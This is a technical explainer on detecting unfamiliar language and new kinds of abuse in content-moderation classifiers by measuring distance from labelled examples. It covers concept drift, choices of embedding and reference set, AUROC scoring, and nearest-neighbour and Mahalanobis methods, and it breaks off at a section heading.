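# Detecting unfamiliar language and new harms in abuse classifiers by distance from labelled examples

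## Why abuse classifiers meet language they were not trained on

An abuse classifier estimates the probability that a post breaks a platform's rules on insults, hate, threats and similar conduct. Platforms use these probabilities to remove posts, hide them or queue them for human moderators. People train the classifier on labelled posts, but it also scores new ones, including those in which users coin insults, give old words a second meaning or find ways of hurting each other that no label covers.

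Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data *out-of-distribution* (OOD) and inputs that resemble it *in-distribution* (ID). Distance-based OOD detection measures how far a new post lies from the labelled examples and treats a large distance as a warning that the classifier's answer has little support in the training data.

### From labelled posts to a probability

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how they built OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier, an old but well-documented system. They defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, and gave annotators detailed instructions for borderline cases. They then took a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that had already been trained on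 a large body of general text, and trained it further on the labelled examples. The resulting classifier has eight outputs, one for each category and subcategory.

In such a model, the transformer first turns the post into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that places the post as a point in a space where posts the model treats as similar lie close together. An output network then turns the embedding into a score $s$, and a fixed formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score into a probability. The points with a score of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, form the decision boundary between abuse and acceptable posts. Training moves this boundary until most of the labelled examples lie on the correct side.

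Labelled examples cover only a small part of what people write. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled, or about 17 in every 100,000. To find more violations, they sent annotators three sets of live prompts: a random sample, prompts that the current model already scored as likely violations, and prompts that scored near 0.5. This raised the yield of violations at least tenfold in every category, but a harmful prompt that the model scores well below 0.5 can reach an annotator only through the random sample.

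Public datasets alone were not enough to train the classifier for live traffic. A version trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 at finding self-harm content in that traffic, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic raised the score to 0.621.

### Confidence far from the examples

When a post is unlike anything in the training data, usually nothing in the model moves its probability back towards 0.5. In the simplest output network, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, the score grows in proportion to the post's distance from the decision boundary, regardless of how many labelled posts lie nearby. A post with a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.88, one twice as far from the boundary gets 0.98, and one four times as far gets 0.9997.

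Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this. The units in a ReLU network pass positive numbers on and replace negative numbers with zero. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the class scores change at constant rates, the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit, and the probability of the top class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards does not fix the problem, and neither does rejecting low-confidence answers, since the confidence is high.

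The same paper gives radial basis function networks as a counterexample. In these networks, each training example contributes to the score according to how close the input is to it. Far from all the examples, the contributions vanish and the probabilities of the $K$ classes all approach $1/K$. Overconfidence far from the data therefore comes from how a network computes its scores, and a classifier built on distances can avoid it.

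The theorem does not carry over directly to posts because it needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that images, which they used in their experiments, have bounded pixel values. Text classifiers face similar limits, because most transformers rescale their internal numbers at every layer. The theorem still offers a mechanism for high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In text, testers at OpenAI found that their model gave high hate scores to posts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. Such a model would confidently mislabel a harmless list of hashtags as hateful, and the reason would not be clear from its score.

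### New posts and new meanings

Language can move away from a training set in two ways. It helps to write $X$ for the text of a post and $Y$ for its correct label. In *covariate shift* the mix of posts changes, $P(X)$, while the right label for any given post stays as it was. Teenagers adopt a new word for "excellent", or a football tournament fills the site with chants. In *concept drift* the relation between text and label changes, $P(Y \mid X)$: the same words now deserve a different label. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define a model's task as exactly this relation, so concept drift means that the task itself has changed since training. (The literature also has *label shift*, where one class becomes more common but its posts read as before.)

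Pure concept drift is harder for a distance-based method to handle, because the text may look familiar. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example. Some users who promote eating disorders tag their videos "#3D", which insiders read as code for "ED" (eating disorder). Platforms cannot simply block the tag, because people who make three-dimensional models also use it. In the paper's illustration, the tag appears with a picture of an empty bowl, the word "breakfast" and a song about wanting a perfect body, and each element is harmless alone.

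Words that gain an abusive sense commonly keep their old one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, started from 21,263 entries in existing lists of offensive words and ended with 19 everyday words that had gained a derogatory sense and kept the ordinary one. They also cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues, in which hate speech models lost more than 10 to 15% of their macro F1 on posts from a period far from that of the training data. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms.

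Monitoring overall drift in the language may not be enough to catch such changes. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The short letter sequences in the two batches differed by 0.08, far below the study's alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking someone's identity rose by about 3 percentage points, and toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 points, to 7.7% of all comments.

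The result is in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Xin and colleagues chose the alarm threshold of 0.30 themselves, and it may be too high, since the alarm did not go off (at 0.28) when they switched to a dataset of deliberately difficult hate speech. A classifier will also miss more comments in total if more toxic comments arrive, even if it has not got any worse.

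### Newer models, same difficulty

Moderation is moving towards large language models, whose broad training data might make the problem of unfamiliar language obsolete. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports the deprecation of Perspective API, for years a standard toxicity classifier, and a broader shift to generative models.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o, on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years, even though its training data ran into 2023. They suggest that models rely on older word associations, for which the training data contains more evidence. They did not try to separate this from other causes, and the later posts may simply have been harder to classify.

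Their other, cleaner experiment used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces one word with a recent coinage but keeps the meaning, so the label should stay the same. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Some models got perfect scores by giving every sentence the same label.

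None of these models is at the frontier any more, but *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found that even strong language models frequently fail to detect coded language in Chinese online reviews. Newer models are trained on more recent text, but users keep inventing coded language after the training cutoff.

### Two reasons to be unsure

A classifier may give a post a probability of 0.5 because nobody has labelled anything like it, which leaves the classifier no basis for an answer (*epistemic* uncertainty). It may also do so when there are plenty of similar posts but people disagree about them, in which case the uncertainty comes from the case itself (*aleatoric* uncertainty).

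Suppose ten moderators look at a sarcastic remark about a politician, and five call it abusive. Asking a hundred more moderators would measure the split more precisely but would not produce a right answer. But if the uncertainty is about a word that appeared last week, a few labels from people who know the word may be enough to resolve it.

Annotators in this field often disagree. When three annotators marked the *Hatevolution* sentences as hateful or not, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That counts as substantial agreement, but one of the three still dissented on a fair number of sentences. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to align their annotators and still call the boundaries between their categories inherently subjective. Shaveet and colleagues note that the same exercise video can worsen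 one viewer's body image without affecting another's. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the annotator can see, since a reply that people disagree about when they read it alone may be clear once they read the rest of the thread.

Distance from the labelled examples indicates only epistemic uncertainty. A contested post can be close to many labelled examples, some labelled abusive and others not, and no measure of distance will flag it as unfamiliar. To find contested posts, a platform also has to check the labels of the nearby examples.

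### What counts as extrapolation

A classifier *extrapolates* when it classifies a post that has few labelled examples near it. Extrapolation is a matter of degree, because examples thin out gradually. It also depends on the embedding, because one model can place a post close to many labelled examples while another places it far from them.

An older and more precise definition uses the *convex hull* of a set of points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around pins in a board. By this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates outside it. But in a space with many dimensions, nearly every new point is outside the hull.

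*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the examples unless there are more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. That threshold is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and a 113-digit number for an embedding of 768 dimensions, a common size.

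Real data behave much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to embed the images of ImageNet, a standard collection with a million training images. When they kept 10 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions 26% did, and with 30 only 1%, even though the test images were of the same kind as the training images. A moderation team that flagged every post outside the hull would therefore flag nearly all posts, familiar or not. The hull can also miss unfamiliar posts, because a point can lie inside it but in a wide gap between two clusters of examples. Distance to the nearest labelled posts avoids both problems in principle, and there are several ways to compute it.

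### Four posts and what a detector should do with them

Imagine a classifier whose labelled examples cover insults, hatred of named groups and threats of violence. Four invented posts arrive.

| Invented post | What it is | What a good detector does |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody asked you, you absolute frimble." | A newly coined insult | Raises an alarm, so that a moderator can label the word abusive |
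| "Too many lanterns on this street. Somebody should put them out." | An ordinary word used as a code for a group of people | Raises an alarm here, and none for paper lanterns at a festival |
| "Her new single is so zindle, I had it on all night." | Harmless new slang | Raises an alarm; once a moderator has labelled such posts harmless, the alarms stop |
| "Apologise by Friday or your whole office gets the fake video I made of you." | A threat of a kind absent from the training labels | Raises an alarm that reaches somebody with the authority to add a category |

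The detector is right to flag the "zindle" post, even though only "frimble" is an insult, because distance measures unfamiliarity and the two words are equally unfamiliar. To flag only the insult, the detector would need the judgment that the moderator is supposed to supply. It would be a mistake to remove the post just because it was flagged.

The system may not need to flag "You absolute frimble" as unfamiliar. Many labelled insults begin with "You absolute", and if the embedding places the post near them, the classifier will probably get it right. "Saw three frimbles at the station" is harder to classify because the rest of the sentence doesn't suggest that "frimbles" is an insult.

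If the video threat is close to the labelled violent threats, the classifier flags it, but under the wrong category. If it is close to office chatter, the classifier lets it through. Every word in the post is common, so it may well not be far from the labelled examples.

The lanterns post is the hardest of the four. Its writer wants insiders to understand it but filters to miss it, and Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) try to measure this balance in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. The post is also a case of concept drift, and a detector trained only on examples where "lanterns" means lamps may not flag it as unusual.

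### Scoring a detector

Researchers often report two numbers when they test OOD detectors, and both treat the OOD posts as the ones to find. Both can be computed from a small example with invented distances. Suppose the zindle post is at distance 0.9 from the labelled examples, the frimble post at 0.8, the video threat at 0.6 and the lanterns post at 0.3. Five familiar posts are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7.

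*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD post has a higher distance than a randomly chosen ID post. Four OOD posts and five ID posts make 20 pairs. The zindle and frimble posts each have a higher distance than all five ID posts, the video threat has a higher distance than four, and the lanterns post has a higher distance than two. The OOD post therefore has the higher distance in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A detector that ranks posts at random scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that OOD posts tend to be closer to the examples than ID posts are.

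AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a platform has to pick one. The *false-alarm rate at 95% recall* is the share of familiar posts that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD posts. With only four OOD posts, catching three gives 75% recall, so the detector has to catch all four, and the threshold has to drop to 0.3 to include the lanterns post. Three of the five familiar posts score above that, so the false-alarm rate is 60%. Without the lanterns post, the AUROC rises to 0.93 and the false-alarm rate falls to 20%, so a test set with no coded abuse would make the detector look much better.

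The zindle alarm counts as a success under both numbers because they measure how well a detector finds unfamiliar posts, not harmful ones. Neither number reflects how rare unfamiliar posts are. Suppose OOD posts were as rare as hateful threats in OpenAI's sample, 170 in a million. Out of a million posts, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which would be a very good result, would catch about 162 of the OOD posts and raise about 50,000 false alarms on familiar ones.

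## Choosing the labelled examples and the embedding to measure from

To measure how far a new post lies from the labelled examples, a moderation team must first choose which posts go into the *reference set*, the stored examples it measures from, and which model turns posts into embeddings.

### Which posts go into the reference set

The simplest reference set contains all the posts in the classifier's training data, both harmless and abusive. If a new post lies far from all of them, the classifier is extrapolating, and no other common design tests for this as directly. Distance from this set can still overestimate the risk of error, because the transformer inside the classifier also learned from a large body of general text and may correctly handle a post that resembles none of the labelled ones.

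Some detectors measure a post's distance from harmless examples only, so they treat abuse as unusual even when the training data contains a lot of it. For example, they should flag "You absolute idiot" even though the classifier may have trained on thousands of similar posts. Such a detector is in effect a second abuse classifier that needs no examples of abuse, and it is little help in telling whether the first one is extrapolating.

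Text embeddings often separate abusive posts from harmless ones poorly. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TAD-Bench*, combined eight embedding models with eight detectors and looked for rare abusive posts (about 3%) among ordinary ones. On their two abuse datasets the AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6, while the best combinations passed 0.95 on email spam. They left the abusive posts in the reference set, which makes the task harder, but the more basic cause they found was that hateful posts lay scattered among harmless ones, whereas spam formed tight clusters of its own. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compares how language models represent several pairs of text types and finds that hateful and non-hateful tweets about the same event are the least separated pair. People who argue about the same event probably use much the same words, whether or not they are abusive.

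The ranking can even reverse. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) warns that toxic posts can lie closer to a harmless reference set than other harmless posts, even when the embedding contains enough information to tell the two apart. Moderators who started with the most distant posts would reach the abuse last. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports better rankings on toxicity benchmarks, with an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.84 for nearest-neighbour distance. However, false-positive rates at the usual 95% setting typically exceeded 80%.

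A team can also keep harmless and abusive examples in separate sets and measure the distance to each, as the gaming platform Roblox does with the two indexes of its Sentinel system. Comparing the two distances shows which set a new post resembles more, but not whether it resembles either. A post at distance 0.1 from both sets and a post at distance 0.9 from both have the same difference, zero, but the first is close to examples with conflicting labels and the second is unfamiliar. To detect extrapolation, the team needs the smaller of the two distances. If the team measures to the single nearest example, the smaller distance equals the distance to the whole training set. It can therefore use one labelled reference set both to compare a post with each class and to detect unfamiliar posts.

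### Whose embedding to use

Many teams build an abuse classifier as OpenAI did, by training a general language model further on labelled posts (*fine-tuning*). They then have two natural choices of embedding. One is the classifier's last hidden layer, from which the output network computes the score. The other comes from a general text encoder, a model trained on broad data to represent text, without the moderation labels.

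Distances measured in the last hidden layer can miss unfamiliar language, even though this layer contains everything the output network has to work with. Fine-tuning trains a network only to get the labels right, so differences that don't help predict the label can be lost, and two very different posts can end up at nearly the same point. For example, a network that has learned to ignore unfamiliar nouns may place "Saw three frimbles at the station" among harmless posts about stations. The post then gets a low distance score and is not flagged. The small distance shows that the output network is receiving familiar input, but not that an earlier layer has discarded the unfamiliar word.

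A general encoder's embedding also reflects length, formality, topic and layout, whether or not they matter to the classifier. On a site mostly about football, a harmless recipe may lie far from every labelled post even though the classifier classifies it correctly, and flagging it would waste a moderator's time.

### What the 2023 comparisons found

Three groups tested these ideas in 2023 on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model whose base version has about 110 million parameters. The model is now outdated, but the experiments compare the two kinds of embedding under controlled conditions.

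Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, divided out-of-distribution texts into those that belong to the training classes but differ in source or style (*non-semantic shift*) and those that belong to classes absent from the training data (*semantic shift*). The researchers built four pairs of datasets for each type and ran the same detectors on RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. Five of the eight pairs show the pattern. The numbers are AUROCs for nearest-neighbour distance.

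| Training data | OOD texts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Tweets labelled for toxicity | Wikipedia comments | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| News on five topics | News on other topics | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant | Requests of other kinds | 0.83 | 0.98 |

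Fine-tuning made it harder to recognise a new source or style and easier to recognise a new class. Chen and colleagues also report the share of OOD texts that a detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of the ID texts through. Fine-tuning raised this share from an average of 29% to 81% over the four non-semantic pairs, and lowered it from 64% to 33% over the four semantic pairs.

To find the cause, they fine-tuned the model on short reviews of films and repeatedly tested whether a simple classifier could still read two facts from the embedding: the sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither fact helps to tell a positive review from a negative one. As training went on, the model classified reviews better, but the two facts became harder to read and the detector got worse at spotting long reviews. They also tried training methods that keep the model closer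 to its original state. The best of these cut the misses under non-semantic shift from 81% to 60%, which supports the explanation that fine-tuning weakens the detector by obscuring information the task doesn't need. However, the original model missed only 30% with the same detector.

The two toxicity rows are the only abuse data in the comparison, and a detector could do well on them by measuring length, because the tweets average 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the Wikipedia comments 68. The rows also don't test new insults or new kinds of abuse, because both datasets use the same two labels.

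The type of shift is also confounded with the number of classes, because all four classifiers in the non-semantic tests had two classes, while those in the semantic tests had between 4 and 150. A network trained to separate 150 kinds of request must preserve many distinctions, some of which will help to identify a new kind. A network with a single yes-or-no output for abuse can discard far more. Fine-tuning may therefore help such a classifier less in spotting new classes, but these experiments don't measure how much less.

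*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) reached a similar result using newsgroup posts as the ID data and seven other datasets, including film reviews and image captions, as OOD data. With the original RoBERTa, nearest-neighbour distance scored an AUROC of at least 0.988 on every pair and beat all the fine-tuned versions. These are easy pairs, though, since newsgroup posts average 289 tokens by Chen and colleagues' count and several of the other datasets contain texts of fewer than 20.

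When Uppaal and colleagues split one collection of news headlines into familiar and unseen topics, the model detected the unseen topics less well before fine-tuning (0.816) than after (0.925). With Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from the centre of each class, it scored 0.550 before fine-tuning, barely better than chance, and 0.877 after. The angles between the class centres, which averaged about 3 degrees before fine-tuning and 89 degrees after, help to explain this. The original model placed all the headlines close together, so unseen topics fell among the familiar ones.

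Spotting a new kind of abuse on a platform is more like this second experiment than the first, because the new posts come from the same site as the others, are about as long and cover the same topics. An encoder that separates newsgroups from film reviews almost perfectly may do much worse at telling these posts apart.

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compared eight detectors, all on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, a method that combines the embedding with the class scores, did best overall. For a classifier trained on news headlines, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.80 on unseen news categories and 0.93 on tweets, against 0.74 and 0.75 for the classifier's own confidence. Nearest-neighbour distance was much weaker on familiar headlines with their words in random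 order (0.68). A fine-tuned classifier can apparently largely ignore word order, which makes it harder to detect abuse that depends on how ordinary words are combined.

The harm from fine-tuning also varies between training runs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on long film reviews and scored 0.86 at spotting short ones, while Baran and colleagues scored 0.98 on nearly the same task. The two groups trained for different lengths of time and prepared the data differently, and either could explain the gap. A team should measure the effect on its own classifier rather than rely on published figures.

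### Newer embedding models

Many newer encoders are much larger than RoBERTa. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested 33 embeddings, from older models such as BERT to versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each reference set contained only texts from the classes they treated as normal. The two best embeddings on every dataset came from large language models, and a simple nearest-neighbour method did as well as deep-learning detectors.

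The gains were smaller in a test that resembles abuse detection. Xiao and Fan had no abuse dataset, but they used positive film reviews as the reference set and negative ones as the texts to find. Positive and negative reviews share their topic and most of their vocabulary, as hostile and friendly posts in one thread often do. Averaged over ten detectors, the AUROC on short reviews rose from 0.54 with BERT to 0.72 with the best version of Mistral. On long reviews, no embedding got above 0.57.

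The method for merging each token's numbers into one embedding also made a large difference. On text-message spam, one version of Mistral scored 0.65 when Xiao and Fan averaged over all tokens and 0.84 when they used only the last one. Averaging did better on other datasets, so a team has to test both on its own posts.

A larger embedding model does not always perform better. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares three current encoders of about 0.6 billion parameters (Qwen3-Embedding, Jina v3 and Multilingual E5) and reports nearly identical results. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding did better, but the 8-billion-parameter version did not improve on it. The task was to recognise peer reviews written by AI, so this is only indirect evidence for moderation. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, claim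 state-of-the-art results with a very small encoder in detecting requests outside a digital assistant's known tasks. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the same encoder performed about as well as much larger models on email spam but worse on offensive language.

The internal layers of a large language model used as the classifier have this problem too. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trained toxicity detectors on one dataset and tested them on ToxiGen, a collection of abuse that largely avoids obvious slurs. With Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers got 79.6% right, while a method that used the changes in those numbers from layer to layer got 84.2%. The paper's explanation is that the raw numbers mostly record which words are present, so a detector trained on them overfits to the toxic vocabulary of its training set. Distances measured in such a layer could have the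 same bias and place politely worded abuse among harmless posts.

None of these studies compares a fine-tuned embedding with a current general one on new abuse from a single platform, so the choice between the two kinds of embedding is still based largely on the 2023 experiments and on reasoning about how fine-tuning works.

### Defects in the examples

**Near-duplicates.** Spam campaigns and copied jokes fill a training set with almost identical posts. If a detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest example, five copies of one post make everything near it look well supported. A team can spot the problem when a post's nearest neighbours are all very close and have the same wording. Near-duplicates may explain why nearest-neighbour distance with OpenAI's largest embedding model scored 0.17 on text-message spam in Cao and colleagues' tests, far below chance. The reference set included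 spam, which formed compact clusters, so a spam message's nearest neighbours were probably other spam messages. Keeping one copy of each post helps. The team should also remove test posts that have a copy in the reference set, because their near-zero distances make the detector look better than it is.

Mislabelled examples can distort the embedding from the classifier's own layer, but they don't change nearest-neighbour distances in a general encoder, which doesn't use labels. With either embedding, they mislead anyone who reads the neighbours' labels. Nearly identical posts with opposite labels are a sign of mislabelling, but some of these pairs reflect real disagreement between annotators, so a person has to review them before changing anything.

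When the labelled examples lack a language or dialect, alarms concentrate on the people who use it, including on their harmless posts. A missing language is easy to notice. Baran and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.996 at separating texts in nine other languages from English headlines. A missing dialect may cause a smaller rise in distance, which the team can find by comparing alarm rates on harmless posts across communities. Raising the alarm threshold for everyone would hide the gap in the labelled examples. The team can close it by labelling more posts from the affected community and retraining the classifier on them.

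**Stale examples.** As vocabulary changes, the typical distance of new posts rises from month to month, though old words with new meanings, such as "#3D", may not cause this rise. Old examples belong in the reference set as long as the current classifier learned from them, because without them the set no longer describes what the classifier was trained on. Each example should be stored with its date, and the example should be deleted when the next training run leaves it out.

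When posts vary in length, a detector whose distances rise or fall steadily with word count may be measuring length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, one detector's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the comparison was restricted to messages of similar length. A quick first check is to plot distance against length for familiar posts only.

### A configuration to start with

A reasonable reference set is the full training data of the classifier now in use, with only one post kept from each group of near-duplicates. Distance from this set helps show whether the classifier is extrapolating. Each post should carry its label, date, language and length. The labels let the team compare harmless and abusive neighbours without building separate sets, and the other details let it see the defects described above.

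The team should measure nearest-neighbour distance in both the classifier's own layer and a general encoder's embedding, because a message can be far from the labelled examples in one and close to them in the other. Using the classifier's layer adds almost no computation, since the classifier produces it anyway. For the general encoder, a current model of about 0.6 billion parameters is a sensible start, and it should be multilingual if users write in several languages. Nearest-neighbour distance is simple and was among the best methods in tests by Baran and colleagues and by Xiao and Fan.

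Distances from two embeddings are on different scales, so the team has to convert them before it can combine them. Chen and colleagues did this with Mahalanobis distances and report similar results with nearest-neighbour ones. They took ID posts held back from training, computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the distances in each embedding, and replaced every distance $d$ with

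$$z = \frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

They then averaged the two values, which missed 28.7% of the OOD texts over all their tests. Taking the larger value instead missed 30.1%. The larger value is probably still the better choice for moderation, despite missing slightly more texts. A post with $z = 0$ in the classifier's layer and $z = 4$ in the general encoder averages only 2, which may not be enough to raise an alarm. Taking the larger value keeps the 4, and the moderator can see which embedding it came from.

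If the team can use only one embedding, the choice depends on how many categories the classifier has. A classifier with many categories has probably preserved enough distinctions for its own layer to be useful. If the classifier has a single yes-or-no output, the general encoder is the safer place to start, because fine-tuning may have removed the differences that would make a new kind of abuse stand out.

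## Computing nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance

Once a team has a reference set and an embedding, it needs a formula to give each new post a single distance. Nearest-neighbour distance compares the post with individual stored examples, while Mahalanobis distance compares it with the centre of each class, accounting for the spread around the centres. Researchers developed both mainly on images, and most of the measurements below also come from images.

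### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of every example in the reference set, divide each one by its length, and store the results. Every stored embedding now has length 1.
2. Compute the new post's embedding and divide it by its length in the same way.
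3. Measure the straight-line distance from the new post to every stored example and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the $k$-th distance in the list as the score, and report the post as unfamiliar if the score is above the alarm threshold.

If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of post $x$, the score is

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert},$$

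where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored example.

Many search tools report *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, instead of distance. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, each determines the other:

$$\lVert u-v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2(1-\cos\theta).$$

A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$, and a cosine of 0.6 gives $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$. Both measures rank posts identically, but a threshold set for one must be converted before it is used with the other. An alarm at distance 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875.

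In tests by Sun and colleagues on a network trained on ImageNet, dividing each embedding by its length lowered the *miss rate* (the share of OOD images missed when 95% of the ID images pass) by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so the embeddings of two familiar images could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

The score also has a statistical meaning. If $n$ is the number of examples and $m$ the number of dimensions, the density of examples around the post is roughly proportional to

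$$\frac{k}{n\, r_k^{\,m-1}},$$

so a large $r_k$ means that examples are sparse there. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ gives the same decisions as the optimal rule computed from this estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to turn up anywhere outside the dense regions. Coded abuse breaks this assumption, because its writers choose words that will place their posts among ordinary ones.

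### How many neighbours to count

$k$ sets how many labelled examples a region needs before posts in it count as familiar. With $k = 1$, a single odd example makes everything near it look familiar. A larger $k$ avoids this but can make posts from small groups look unfamiliar. Suppose the reference set has eight examples of blackmail and $k$ is 10. A new blackmail post may be very close to all eight, but its tenth-nearest neighbour is some other kind of post, so it gets a high score. The high score may still be right if eight examples were too few for the classifier to learn to recognise blackmail.

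Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept a random 1% of ImageNet, the best value fell to 10. The density formula explains this because it depends on the ratio of $k$ to $n$. With a hundredth of the examples, a hundredth of the neighbours covers about the same area. A value of $k$ copied from a paper is therefore of little use unless the reference sets are about the same size. Averaging the distances to all $k$ neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the $k$-th.

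Image collections like these have similar numbers of examples in every class, while abuse datasets may have thousands of insults and a few dozen threats. A sensible rule is to keep $k$ below the size of the smallest category the team wants to treat as covered. In many abuse datasets, that means a value between 5 and 20 after the team removes near-duplicates.

### The cost of searching

An exact search compares the new post with every stored example. With 100,000 examples and embeddings of 768 numbers each, this takes about 77 million multiplications per post and 307 megabytes of memory at four bytes per number. An ordinary server can do this in milliseconds. In the ImageNet test, which had over a million examples of 2,048 numbers each, an exact search raised the time per image from about 7 milliseconds to about 10.

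With hundreds of millions of examples, a team would need *approximate search*. One common method sorts the examples into groups in advance and searches only the groups closest to the new post. If the search misses a true neighbour, it returns a more distant one. The score can therefore be too high but never too low, as long as the search computes distances exactly. These errors cause extra alarms, so a team should set its threshold using the same approximate search that it will run on live posts.

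Sampling the reference set is simpler. Sun and colleagues got a miss rate of 54.3% with 1% of ImageNet and 54.7% with all of it. Random sampling is riskier for abuse data, though. If the training data contains 50 examples of a rare threat, a 1% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and the detector would treat that threat as unfamiliar. A team that has to shrink its reference set should sample the common categories and keep every example of the rare ones.

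### Distance to a class centre

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the widely used Mahalanobis detector. It models each class as a Gaussian cloud, a cluster that is densest at its centre and thins out smoothly. The centre $\mu_c$ of class $c$ is the average embedding of its examples. To measure the spread, one subtracts from every example the centre of its own class and computes the *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$ of what remains. This matrix records how much the examples vary in each direction, and all the classes share it. The score of a new embedding $z$ is

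$$M(z) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance. Papers usually leave out the square root because it doesn't change the ranking.

The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to differences in directions where the examples vary little. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. A post 2 units to the right of the centre scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while a post 2 units above it scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The second score is higher because familiar posts often lie 2 units to the side of the centre but almost never 2 units above it.

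Lee and colleagues refined the method by changing each input slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class and by combining scores from every layer of the network. Later work mostly uses only the last hidden layer. The change to the input does not carry over directly to text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount.

Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same spread and orientation, which is often wrong. Sun and colleagues tested their embeddings and rejected the hypothesis that each class was Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance unrealistic, since networks tend to spread each class outward from the origin in its own direction. The detector can still work when these assumptions fail, but its score then doesn't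 translate into a reliable probability.

### Too few examples for the dimension

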